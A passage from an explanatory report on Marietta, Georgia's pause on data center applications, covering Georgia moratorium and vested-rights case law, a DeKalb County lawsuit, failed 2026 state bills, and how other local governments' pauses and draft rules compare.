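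A company that persuaded a court to throw out Marietta's pause might not gain much. The city would have to consider the company's application, but on most land the company would still need a rezoning, which the council could reject.

### A pause cannot be a system of favors

The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Davidson Mineral Properties, Inc. v. Monroe County* (1987) shows the risk of exemptions to a moratorium. Monroe County had no zoning when its commissioners adopted a "Moratorium on Commercial Development" in 1985. The moratorium had no end date and banned all new commercial development unless the commissioners gave permission. The commissioners considered 24 building permit applications before Davidson's and refused only one. They then refused Davidson's plan for a rock quarry after opponents came to a hearing.

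The court found the county's resolutions void because the commissioners had unlimited discretion and applicants had no criteria to meet. It also held that the county could not block the quarry based on a zoning ordinance it had not yet adopted. The justices did not decide whether a county may adopt a temporary moratorium, because the resolutions instead required applicants to get the commissioners' permission.

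Marietta's pause has an end date, and its two exemptions are based on a pending application and a completed rezoning. The council would come closer to repeating Monroe County's mistake if it began exempting new projects one at a time without written criteria.

Savannah wrote its moratorium ordinance with these cases in mind. The ordinance cites the Roswell and Monroe County rulings, sets a maximum length for the moratorium, includes criteria for exceptions and requires a study. It also mistakenly attributes the approval of a moratorium in the Carson dispute to the state supreme court. That holding came from the Court of Appeals, while the supreme court had ruled only on whether Carson had a vested right to build.

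### Could 541 days amount to a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. The main case on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had halted nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a regional plan. Landowners argued that losing all use of their property for that long automatically entitled them to compensation.

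The US Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that courts should instead weigh the circumstances, including the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. The University of North Carolina School of Government quotes the Court's observation that planners generally see moratoria as "an essential tool of successful development".

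The majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. But it refused to make one year the limit, because the trial court had found 32 months reasonable for the planning work.

Marietta's pause is about 14 months shorter than Tahoe's but still lasts more than a year. Its economic effect is also much smaller, because a Marietta owner can still open a shop or a warehouse if the zoning allows it, while the Tahoe owners could build almost nothing. An owner who has lost only the chance to propose a data center would struggle to show that the city had taken the property.

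Under Georgia's own zoning test, courts presume that a zoning ordinance is valid, according to *Zoning Issues Facing Metro City And County Attorneys*. To overcome that presumption, an owner needs clear and convincing evidence that the restriction is a significant detriment and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morality or welfare.

A pause has an obvious public purpose while city staff are studying noise or drafting standards. If the city does no such work for a year, an owner can argue that it has banned data centers without voting for a ban. The Roswell majority contrasted that city's one-month pause with a Minneapolis "hold order" on a building permit, which had lasted nine years before a Minnesota court declared it void.

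The November draft shows Marietta did real work during the first pause, but the council then tabled it. A developer's lawyer could therefore argue that the city had already finished the job the pause was for. The council's best answer is that residents had not had a proper chance to comment on the rules. That answer would be much more convincing if the city held hearings early in 2027.

### Why did Prime Storage call the zoning unconstitutional?

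Prime Storage included a formal "constitutional challenge" in its rezoning application, arguing that the property's CRC zoning deprived the company of property without due process, denied it equal protection and took property without compensation.

This objection was mostly a precaution. In Georgia, an owner must raise a constitutional challenge to zoning with the local zoning authority before taking it to court, as the Supreme Court of Georgia (2003) noted. Lawyers therefore file the objection before the council votes, in case they need to sue.

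The document in the City of Marietta file reads like a standard form. It is worded as a request for a rezoning "from the existing category of CRC to the category of CRC", apparently because nobody adapted it for an additional use. The claim would have been weak because city staff had found that the storage business was economically viable under the existing zoning. Prime Storage had no reason to pursue it after the council's approval in August. The claim did not challenge the moratorium, which the council had not yet adopted when the company applied.

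### When does an owner have a vested right to build?

A vested right lets an owner proceed under the old rules even after the local government changes them. The main Georgia case comes from Marietta's own county. In the Supreme Court of Georgia's *WMM Properties, Inc. v. Cobb County* (1986), the justices collected the ways in which an owner can acquire one:

- The local government has issued a building permit.
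- The owner has filed a proper application for a building permit, which fixes the zoning rules that apply to it.
- Officials have approved a development plan, formally or informally, and the owner has spent money in reliance on it.
- Officials have given assurances that a permit will probably follow, and the owner has made substantial expenditures in reliance on them.

Cobb County approved WMM's plans for a mobile home development on 156 acres, then imposed new stipulations. It cut the density from eight homes per acre to five, widened the buffer from 25 feet to 200, and allowed access only from a road 1,800 feet away across a swamp. The court held that WMM could build without meeting the new stipulations. A local government therefore can't get around a vested right by attaching severe conditions instead of rezoning the land.

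The rule that an application is enough by itself is unusually generous to developers. A dissent in the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Banks County v. Chambers of Georgia, Inc.* called it the minority rule. The rule also helps explain why local governments adopt moratoria quickly. Forsyth County said it did not want to become "inundated" with applications while it changed its code.

Whether a moratorium can stop a project can depend on what happened before it was adopted. In *Cannon v. Clayton County* (1985), landowners had applied to build a mobile home park that the zoning allowed, spent money on the project and received assurances from officials before the county adopted a moratorium. The Supreme Court of Georgia held that the county could not use the moratorium to stop them.

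In *Brown v. Carson* (2022), the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled against Carson, who had applied after Forsyth County's pause began. Carson claimed to have spent more than $83,000 on plans and studies, but the county's planning director had only confirmed what the zoning code allowed at the time. The court held that this "neutral statement of the present zoning" did not assure Carson of a permit.

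These rules mainly protect uses that the zoning already allows. A company that wants Marietta to rezone commercial land for a data center has no vested right to approval, so the pause mostly blocks requests that the council could already refuse. The council also exempted Bells Ferry Road, which avoided a dispute with the owner who had the most obvious grounds to sue.

The answer is less certain for other industrial land. Marietta's code doesn't define data centers, so an owner might argue that a data center already counts as a permitted industrial use.

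### Does the Bells Ferry Road owner have a vested right?

The owner has a plausible claim, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. The most helpful precedent is a 1966 ruling about a shopping center in Gwinnett County. The state supreme court held that the county could not revoke a rezoning after a developer had spent substantial sums relying on it.

In *Spalding County v. East Enterprises, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court of Georgia applied the same principle to a mobile home park. The developer had paid $85,000 for the land and a $9,800 finder's fee, but less than $10,000 for surveys, plans and studies. An owner may therefore have spent enough even before starting construction. However, the county commissioners had told the developer that the plans met the zoning requirements.

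The developer at Bells Ferry Road requested and received a rezoning specifically for a data center. A court would also need to know how much the developer spent after June 2025, whether it bought the land or only had a contract, and whether officials approved detailed plans or said that permits would follow. None of this is in the news coverage. The city said that negotiations over electricity had stalled, which is some evidence that officials had not assured the developer of permits, though a power contract is separate from a building permit.

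The older cases may also be open to question. In a footnote to *Brown v. Carson*, the Supreme Court of Georgia noted that rights based on official assurances seem to conflict with a state law that prevents officials from binding the public when they exceed their powers, but it left that question for another case.

If the council changed the site's zoning, the owner would have to take any vested-right claim to the city before going to court, according to *Vested Rights And Nonconforming Uses*. But while the exemption lasts, the owner has the simpler option of filing a proper building permit application under the current zoning. If the council wants to reverse the 2025 decision, waiting until the end of 2027 gives the owner more time to file.

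### What are developers claiming in DeKalb County?

DeKalb County, east of Atlanta, faces a dispute of this kind. Shadowbox Studios, a film studio company, sued the county for $30 million on 7 August 2026, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). The company alleges that the county told it for three years that it could build a data center on its land. It says it spent millions on the property before the county adopted and repeatedly extended a moratorium.

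The complaint includes an email in which county planning staff acknowledged that the zoning ordinance did not list data centers. But they wrote that the use "felt more in line with communications" and would be allowed by right in two industrial districts.

The next day, WSB-TV's *Another company says DeKalb leaders promised they could build a data center* (2026) reported that a second company was making a similar claim, but only one had sued. The county commissioners did not discuss the projects at their meeting on 11 August. Commissioner Nicole Massiah, who had suspected for months that staff were making such promises, expected a court to decide the dispute unless the parties settled. No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

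The email is better evidence than Carson had, because DeKalb's staff interpreted a code that didn't mention the use and told the company it would be allowed, while Carson got confirmation of a rule anyone could look up. But the Board of Commissioners never approved the department's written promises. *Vested Rights, Grandfathering, And Moratoria*, a guide from a Georgia law firm, argues that a mistaken assurance about a use that was never lawful should not create a vested right, though it concedes that courts often miss this point.

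Much may therefore depend on whether the staff's interpretation was wrong. WSB-TV describes the land as not zoned for data centers. But if staff had the authority to classify a new use and did so reasonably, the company could argue that the zoning had always allowed a data center.

The owners in the Clayton County and Cobb County cases won the right to build, but neither opinion awarded them damages. Shadowbox would need a legal basis for the $30 million as well as for a permit, and the county may claim sovereign immunity, which protects governments from many lawsuits.

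Marietta's code does not define data centers, the same gap that led to the email in DeKalb. Until the council adds a definition, a helpful reply from city staff to an owner of industrial land could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Have state lawmakers limited local pauses?

State lawmakers proposed limits on local moratoria in 2026, but none of the bills passed. The strictest was the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 611* (2026), the Georgia Landowners Protection Act. It would have capped moratoria on zoning decisions, and on permits for commercial and residential property, at 90 days. It would also have barred local governments from renewing a zoning moratorium for a year after it expired, and required them to give 45 days' notice, with evidence of the need, before adopting one. If a pause lasted longer than 90 days, owners could have sued for lost property value and for costs such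 as loan interest. The bill had exceptions for emergencies.

Marietta's pause is six times as long as that cap. The notice rule would also have prevented the council from responding to the June protest with a moratorium 28 days later, as it did.

FastDemocracy's *SB 611* (2026) lists no action after 3 March, when the Senate sent the bill to a committee. A House bill with the same title died on 2 April, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1315* (2026). The Judicial Council of Georgia's *Weekly Legislative Report* (2026) notes that the General Assembly adjourned that night. This ended the two-year session, so supporters will have to introduce new bills in 2027. Those bills may find support, because the House passed an earlier bill to limit zoning moratoria 127–43, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Bill limiting zoning moratoriums advances*.

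A narrower proposal, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1442* (2026), would have exempted a property from a moratorium if the local government, or an official with power to bind it, had given written approval or support for an identified development. A committee's revised version, the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1442 (SUB)* (2026), removed the reference to officials and required approval or confirmation from the governing authority. Both versions would also have exempted some developments that already had other permits. The committee's change would have mattered in a case like DeKalb's, where staff made the promises. Marietta's council itself voted on the Bells Ferry Road rezoning, so the owner there could have argued for an exemption under either version. BillTrack50's *GA HB1442* (2026) shows that this bill also died on 2 April.

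Other lawmakers wanted the state to impose a pause. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026) would have stopped local governments from issuing permits for new data centers until 1 March 2027. It was still in committee on 28 January, the date of the latest action listed in LegiList's *HB 1012* (2026). The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1059* (2026) proposed a longer halt, from July 2026 through December 2028, while a 14-member commission studied the industry. The commission's report was not due until October 2029, nine months after the halt would have ended.

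Both bills relied on the legislature's constitutional power to protect natural resources and the environment, rather than its power over zoning procedures. A future cap on local moratoria could face a dispute over whether it counts as a zoning procedure. Supporters would say a 90-day limit does, while cities could reply that it takes away part of the zoning power the constitution gave them.

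## How does Marietta's pause compare with those of other local governments?

The Atlanta area had nearly 2,900 MW of data centers under construction in the first half of 2026, more than any other major North American market, according to the real estate firm CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Atlanta passed Northern Virginia for the first time in CBRE's count, with far more capacity under construction than its existing supply of about 1,800 MW. CBRE measures projects by the electricity they are likely to use and typically leaves out those that companies build for themselves, as Hansen explained in *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (2026), so the actual total is probably higher. The 18 MW project at Powers Ferry Place equals 0.6% of CBRE's figure.

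Many local governments in the region have paused applications while they write rules. Marietta's pause is one of the longest, at 541 days if it runs to the end of 2027.

| Government | Start | Length and extensions | Size threshold | Exempt or outside its reach | Permanent rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta | 8 July 2026 | To 31 December 2026, then to 31 December 2027 | None reported | Powers Ferry Place, Bells Ferry Road | Council tabled a draft in November 2026 |
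| Cobb County | February 2026 | 180 days, then to 24 February 2027 | None reported | Land inside cities | County issued a draft in September 2026 |
| DeKalb County | 2025 | Several extensions, the last known one to 30 September 2026 | None reported | Land inside cities | Commissioners rejected the fourth draft in June 2026 |
| Roswell | January 2026 | 90 days, to 12 April 2026 | None reported | None reported | City began a review in January 2026 |
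| Milton | 15 June 2026 | 30 days, a short extension, then a proposal for up to 180 days more | None reported | None reported | Staff to propose code changes |
| Savannah (proposed) | August 2026 | 155 days, with an option to extend | 10 MW, or conversion of a building of 200,000 square feet or more | Smaller projects, and exceptions under written criteria | Staff to study zoning and infrastructure |
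| Charlotte, North Carolina | 8 June 2026 | 150 days, then to 18 October 2027 at the latest | None reported | Projects approved before the pause | Task force preparing recommendations |

Some of these pauses may have changed since. It is unclear whether Milton's council approved the longer extension in July, whether Savannah's council adopted its ordinance in August, or whether Roswell and DeKalb extended theirs again. Fulton County (2026) mentioned Roswell's moratorium in August, and 95.5 WSB mentioned DeKalb's in November, but neither gave an end date.

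### What the differences do

Savannah's pause would cover data centers with an electrical capacity of at least 10 MW and the conversion of large warehouses, according to the City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026). A threshold like this lets a hospital add a server room without waiting for rules meant for much larger facilities. It would still have covered Prime Storage's data center, which would open at 12 MW.

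Durham County, North Carolina, based its nine-month pause on floor area instead. The pause applies above 100,000 square feet, according to Jones (2026) in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*. Prime Storage plans to use about 43,000 square feet, so its project would exceed Savannah's limit but fall well below Durham's. Power is the better guide to heat, generators and strain on the grid. Floor area is easier to check, but because servers keep getting denser, a limit based on it could allow more powerful projects every year.

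With a 10 MW threshold, Marietta's pause would have little effect, because under Tumlin's 20 MW ceiling it would block only projects between 10 and 20 MW.

Milton started with a 30-day moratorium, which is too short to write a zoning code. Its council then added a short extension to allow time for public notice and a hearing on a longer one, according to the City of Milton's *Council set to vote on another extension of data center moratorium* (2026). This approach is slower and takes more votes, but it gives residents a formal chance to speak before the long pause begins and better protects the city if a developer sues over procedure.

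Charlotte's pause is the closest to Marietta's in length, at up to 497 days. The city planned to spend the first 75 days studying data centers and the next 75 proposing any code changes, according to Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Those 150 days weren't enough, even though Charlotte's code already defined data centers as a land use. After a public hearing on 12 October, the council voted for the longer pause on 26 October.

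Marietta is not unusual in needing more than six months, but its council has not announced a plan for the extra time comparable to Charlotte's. Charlotte has told residents that a task force will continue its work and that the city will hire a consultant to help with detailed requirements and policy language. Charlotte's staff had already held six public engagement sessions and worked with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, on a report about local impacts.

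Marietta's full extra year also gives its council until December 2027 to adopt rules, vote publicly for another extension or let applications resume. Cobb's commissioners must make the same choice by 24 February 2027.

The pauses also differ in what they block. DeKalb County's resolution (2025) covers rezonings, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy, and it applies to expansions of existing data centers. East Cobb News reported that Cobb County officials considered data centers most similar to warehouses or private utilities, which the 1972 code allows by right on light and heavy industrial land. Without a pause, a developer there might not need the commissioners' approval. Most sites in Marietta would need a rezoning, which the council could refuse. Cobb therefore had a stronger reason to act, even though nobody had formally proposed a data center on its land.

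### Why a county's pause stops at the city limits

Cobb County can zone only the land outside its cities. Its first moratorium therefore applied to unincorporated areas, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Cobb County temporarily pauses new data center development*.

Cobb County's commissioners extended their pause by 180 days on Tuesday, August 11, according to WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026). The next day, Marietta's council approved the Powers Ferry Place project. The county's pause covered the residents of Tuxedo Estates and Sun Valley Estates, just outside the city, but it didn't stop Marietta from approving a data center near them.

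If Cobb County's pause ends in February 2027, a developer could apply for a site just outside Marietta while the city's own pause has ten months left. The city could object but would have no vote on the application.

Fulton County, where nearly all the land lies inside cities, focused on tax breaks instead. On 5 August, its commissioners passed a resolution opposing tax breaks for data centers from any development authority in the county, but they could only urge the county's own development authority to stop considering such incentives.

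### Cobb's draft rules

Cobb County had a detailed draft about seven months after its pause began. Its *2026 Code Amendments* (2026) would allow data centers only on light or heavy industrial land, with a special land use permit. The rules would apply above 30,000 square feet "and/or" 3 MW. The county should clarify that wording, since a small building can use a lot of power.

Among other things, the draft would require:

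- a lot of 5 to 30 acres and buildings no taller than 50 feet;
- at least 300 feet between the data center, including its cooling equipment and generators, and the property line beside homes, schools, daycares, churches or parks;
- noise of no more than 65 dBA by day and 55 at night at the boundary with residential property;
- closed-loop cooling, with the developer paying for any infrastructure the site needs;
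- power from off the site, except in an outage, and generator tests only on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m.;
- a bond to cover the cost of restoring the site if the data center closes.

Marietta's tabled draft was stricter than Cobb's about location because it excluded light industrial land. But Cobb's has fixed distances and noise limits, which public descriptions of Marietta's draft don't include. Cobb's nighttime noise limit is 5 decibels below the city's.

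Both disputed Marietta projects would have had trouble meeting the county's draft rules. The Bells Ferry Road site is about an acre too large, and its buildings would have been more than twice the permitted height. The Powers Ferry Place lot is a suitable size, but it is commercial land, and the 300-foot distance could be hard to meet beside an apartment complex.

95.5 WSB's *Cobb County considers changes to housing rules and data center limits* (2026) reports that county commissioners discussed the draft on 22 September and expected to consider it for action in October. It is unclear whether they adopted it. Either way, a pause of ordinary length gave Cobb enough time to produce a serious draft.

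### DeKalb had the time but not the agreement

DeKalb's staff spent about a year on rules and wrote four drafts. The drafts became stricter. In November 2025, DeKalb County's *Application of the Director of Planning and Sustainability to amend Chapter 27* (2025) would have allowed data centers of 20,000 to 100,000 square feet on industrial land without a special permit. By June 2026, DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* required a permit for them and added a 750-foot separation from parks and trails. (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported 750 feet as the new distance from homes, but the county's summary still gives 500 feet for residential land.)

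On 23 June the commissioners voted 5–2 to put off the decision until August, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). Later that day they reconsidered and unanimously rejected the draft. Commissioner Mereda Davis Johnson said both she and the public wanted it denied, as Williams reported in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (2026). Residents complained that the county had published the latest version less than a week earlier.

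Some opponents wanted no data centers at all, and they saw rules for building them as permission. Commissioner LaDena Bolton had pointed out the problem with this earlier in the meeting: "In order to say no to a data center, we have to define them." She was right, at least about a lasting refusal. Rejecting the draft left data centers an undefined use in DeKalb, which had already led county staff to make assurances to developers, and left only a temporary pause to hold back applications. The commissioners had extended that pause two weeks earlier, to 30 September, according to WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026).

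More time alone will not persuade people in Marietta who oppose all data centers to accept an ordinance that permits some.

### Do other pauses produce rules?

Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, paused data center applications for 180 days. Its commissioners have since approved data center rules 4–1 after several weeks of revisions, keeping a 300-foot buffer, according to 95.5 WSB's *Coweta County approves new data center guidelines after months of debate*.

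Cherokee County, Cobb's northern neighbor, extended its data center moratorium by 180 days in August and still had no ordinance for data centers at the time, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026).

Glynn County, on the coast, adopted data center rules without a pause. Its planning commissions had unanimously recommended a 120-day moratorium so that a working group could strengthen the proposed rules. The county commissioners instead adopted the rules immediately and added a requirement to limit the use of drinking water for cooling, The Current GA (2026) reported. This quickly closed the gap in the county's code, and the county can still amend the ordinance. But the planning commissions worried that the ordinance was too weak, and a developer who files a proper application before the county strengthens it may be able to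 build under the weaker rules.

A pause gives elected members time to work on rules, but they still have to agree on them. Local governments can also adopt rules without a pause.

### Atlanta's limits and the search for a ban

There are no reports of a Georgia city turning a pause into a complete ban. Atlanta has come closest, with permanent limits on where data centers can be built. In 2024 the Atlanta City Council banned them within half a mile of high-capacity transit stops and in the zoning district around the Beltline, a loop of trails and parks. A year later the city banned them in several more neighborhoods and required extra permits everywhere else, according to *Atlanta banned data centers in most of the city* (Hansen, 2026).

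Digital Realty, a data center company, asked for an exemption from these rules to build a $500 million project on a vacant, polluted film production site near both a transit station and the Beltline. The project's supporters say some digital infrastructure has to be in the city, much as Prime Storage argued in Marietta. Council member Jason Dozier, who sponsored the limits, disagreed: "Data centers don't belong in intown Atlanta, full stop." Hansen expected a council vote in June 2026, but the outcome is unclear. By August the city was considering stricter regulations and an end to tax incentives, according to *Atlanta eyes new rules for data centers amid community concerns* (Proctor, 2026).

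A council with permanent rules therefore still faces hard cases, but the developer has to explain why it deserves an exception.

Bulloch County, in southeast Georgia, considered a permanent ban on data centers on unincorporated land and rejected it 4–3 on 1 September, with the chairman breaking the tie, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair's tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). At that meeting, Commissioner Nick Newkirk played a 60-decibel noise through a loudspeaker, after measuring similar levels near the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. Marietta's overnight limit at homes is also 60 decibels, so its council might find the demonstration useful. On 1 December, Bulloch's commissioners extended their pause another six months, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026).

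Groton, Connecticut, paused applications for data centers above 5,000 square feet for a year, then banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. That limit would rule out the Prime Storage project but still allow a small server building.

### Are longer pauses better?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recommends a pause of at least 180 days to give residents a real chance to learn about proposals and take part. DeKalb's last-minute draft supports the concern about notice, but DeKalb had far more than 180 days, so a long pause doesn't guarantee that residents will see the final text in time.

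Marietta's first pause was to last 176 days, almost exactly the recommended minimum. The extension brings the total to 541 days, about three times as long. AI Now's advice supports allowing enough time for consultation, but it does little to help decide whether a city needs 200 days or 541.

The industry's main objection is that delay sends investment elsewhere. CBRE reported that customers had already leased more than 80% of the space under construction in its main markets. Pat Lynch, a CBRE executive, said power, infrastructure and approvals now hold construction back, and he expected the next round of investment to go to places that could fix those problems. Construction also employs many people. Tom Mertz, whose company builds data centers, told Hansen that one site in Lithia Springs, west of Atlanta, had about 1,200 tradespeople a day.

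CBRE makes money from real estate deals, so it has an interest in quicker approvals, but its basic point is sound. A developer with a choice of sites will probably avoid one where it can't apply for a year. The regional figures don't yet show much damage, since Atlanta ranked first in construction while several of its local governments had pauses in force. But projects under construction in early 2026 had mostly won approval earlier, so any slowdown would appear later.

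Marietta probably loses little from the pause, since there were no reports of another developer waiting to apply. The industry's objection would matter much more in a county with plenty of industrial land and spare electricity.

### Who turns up to speak?

Crowds at public meetings have been mostly hostile to data centers, but they include only people with the time and motivation to attend. At least a dozen residents spoke against DeKalb's draft in June, and nobody spoke for it. Floyd County adopted its rules before a packed room in August, according to *Floyd County Commission approves data center regs* (Crowder, 2026). Coweta's crowd included some supporters, among them Jason Pease, who warned that foreign countries would take the lead if Americans didn't build data centers locally.

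Elected officials have been more divided than the crowds, as Bulloch's 4–3 vote shows. Marietta's council could learn more about citywide opinion by surveying randomly chosen residents than by holding another crowded meeting, especially if the survey included separate questions about a ban, a small data center and a large one.
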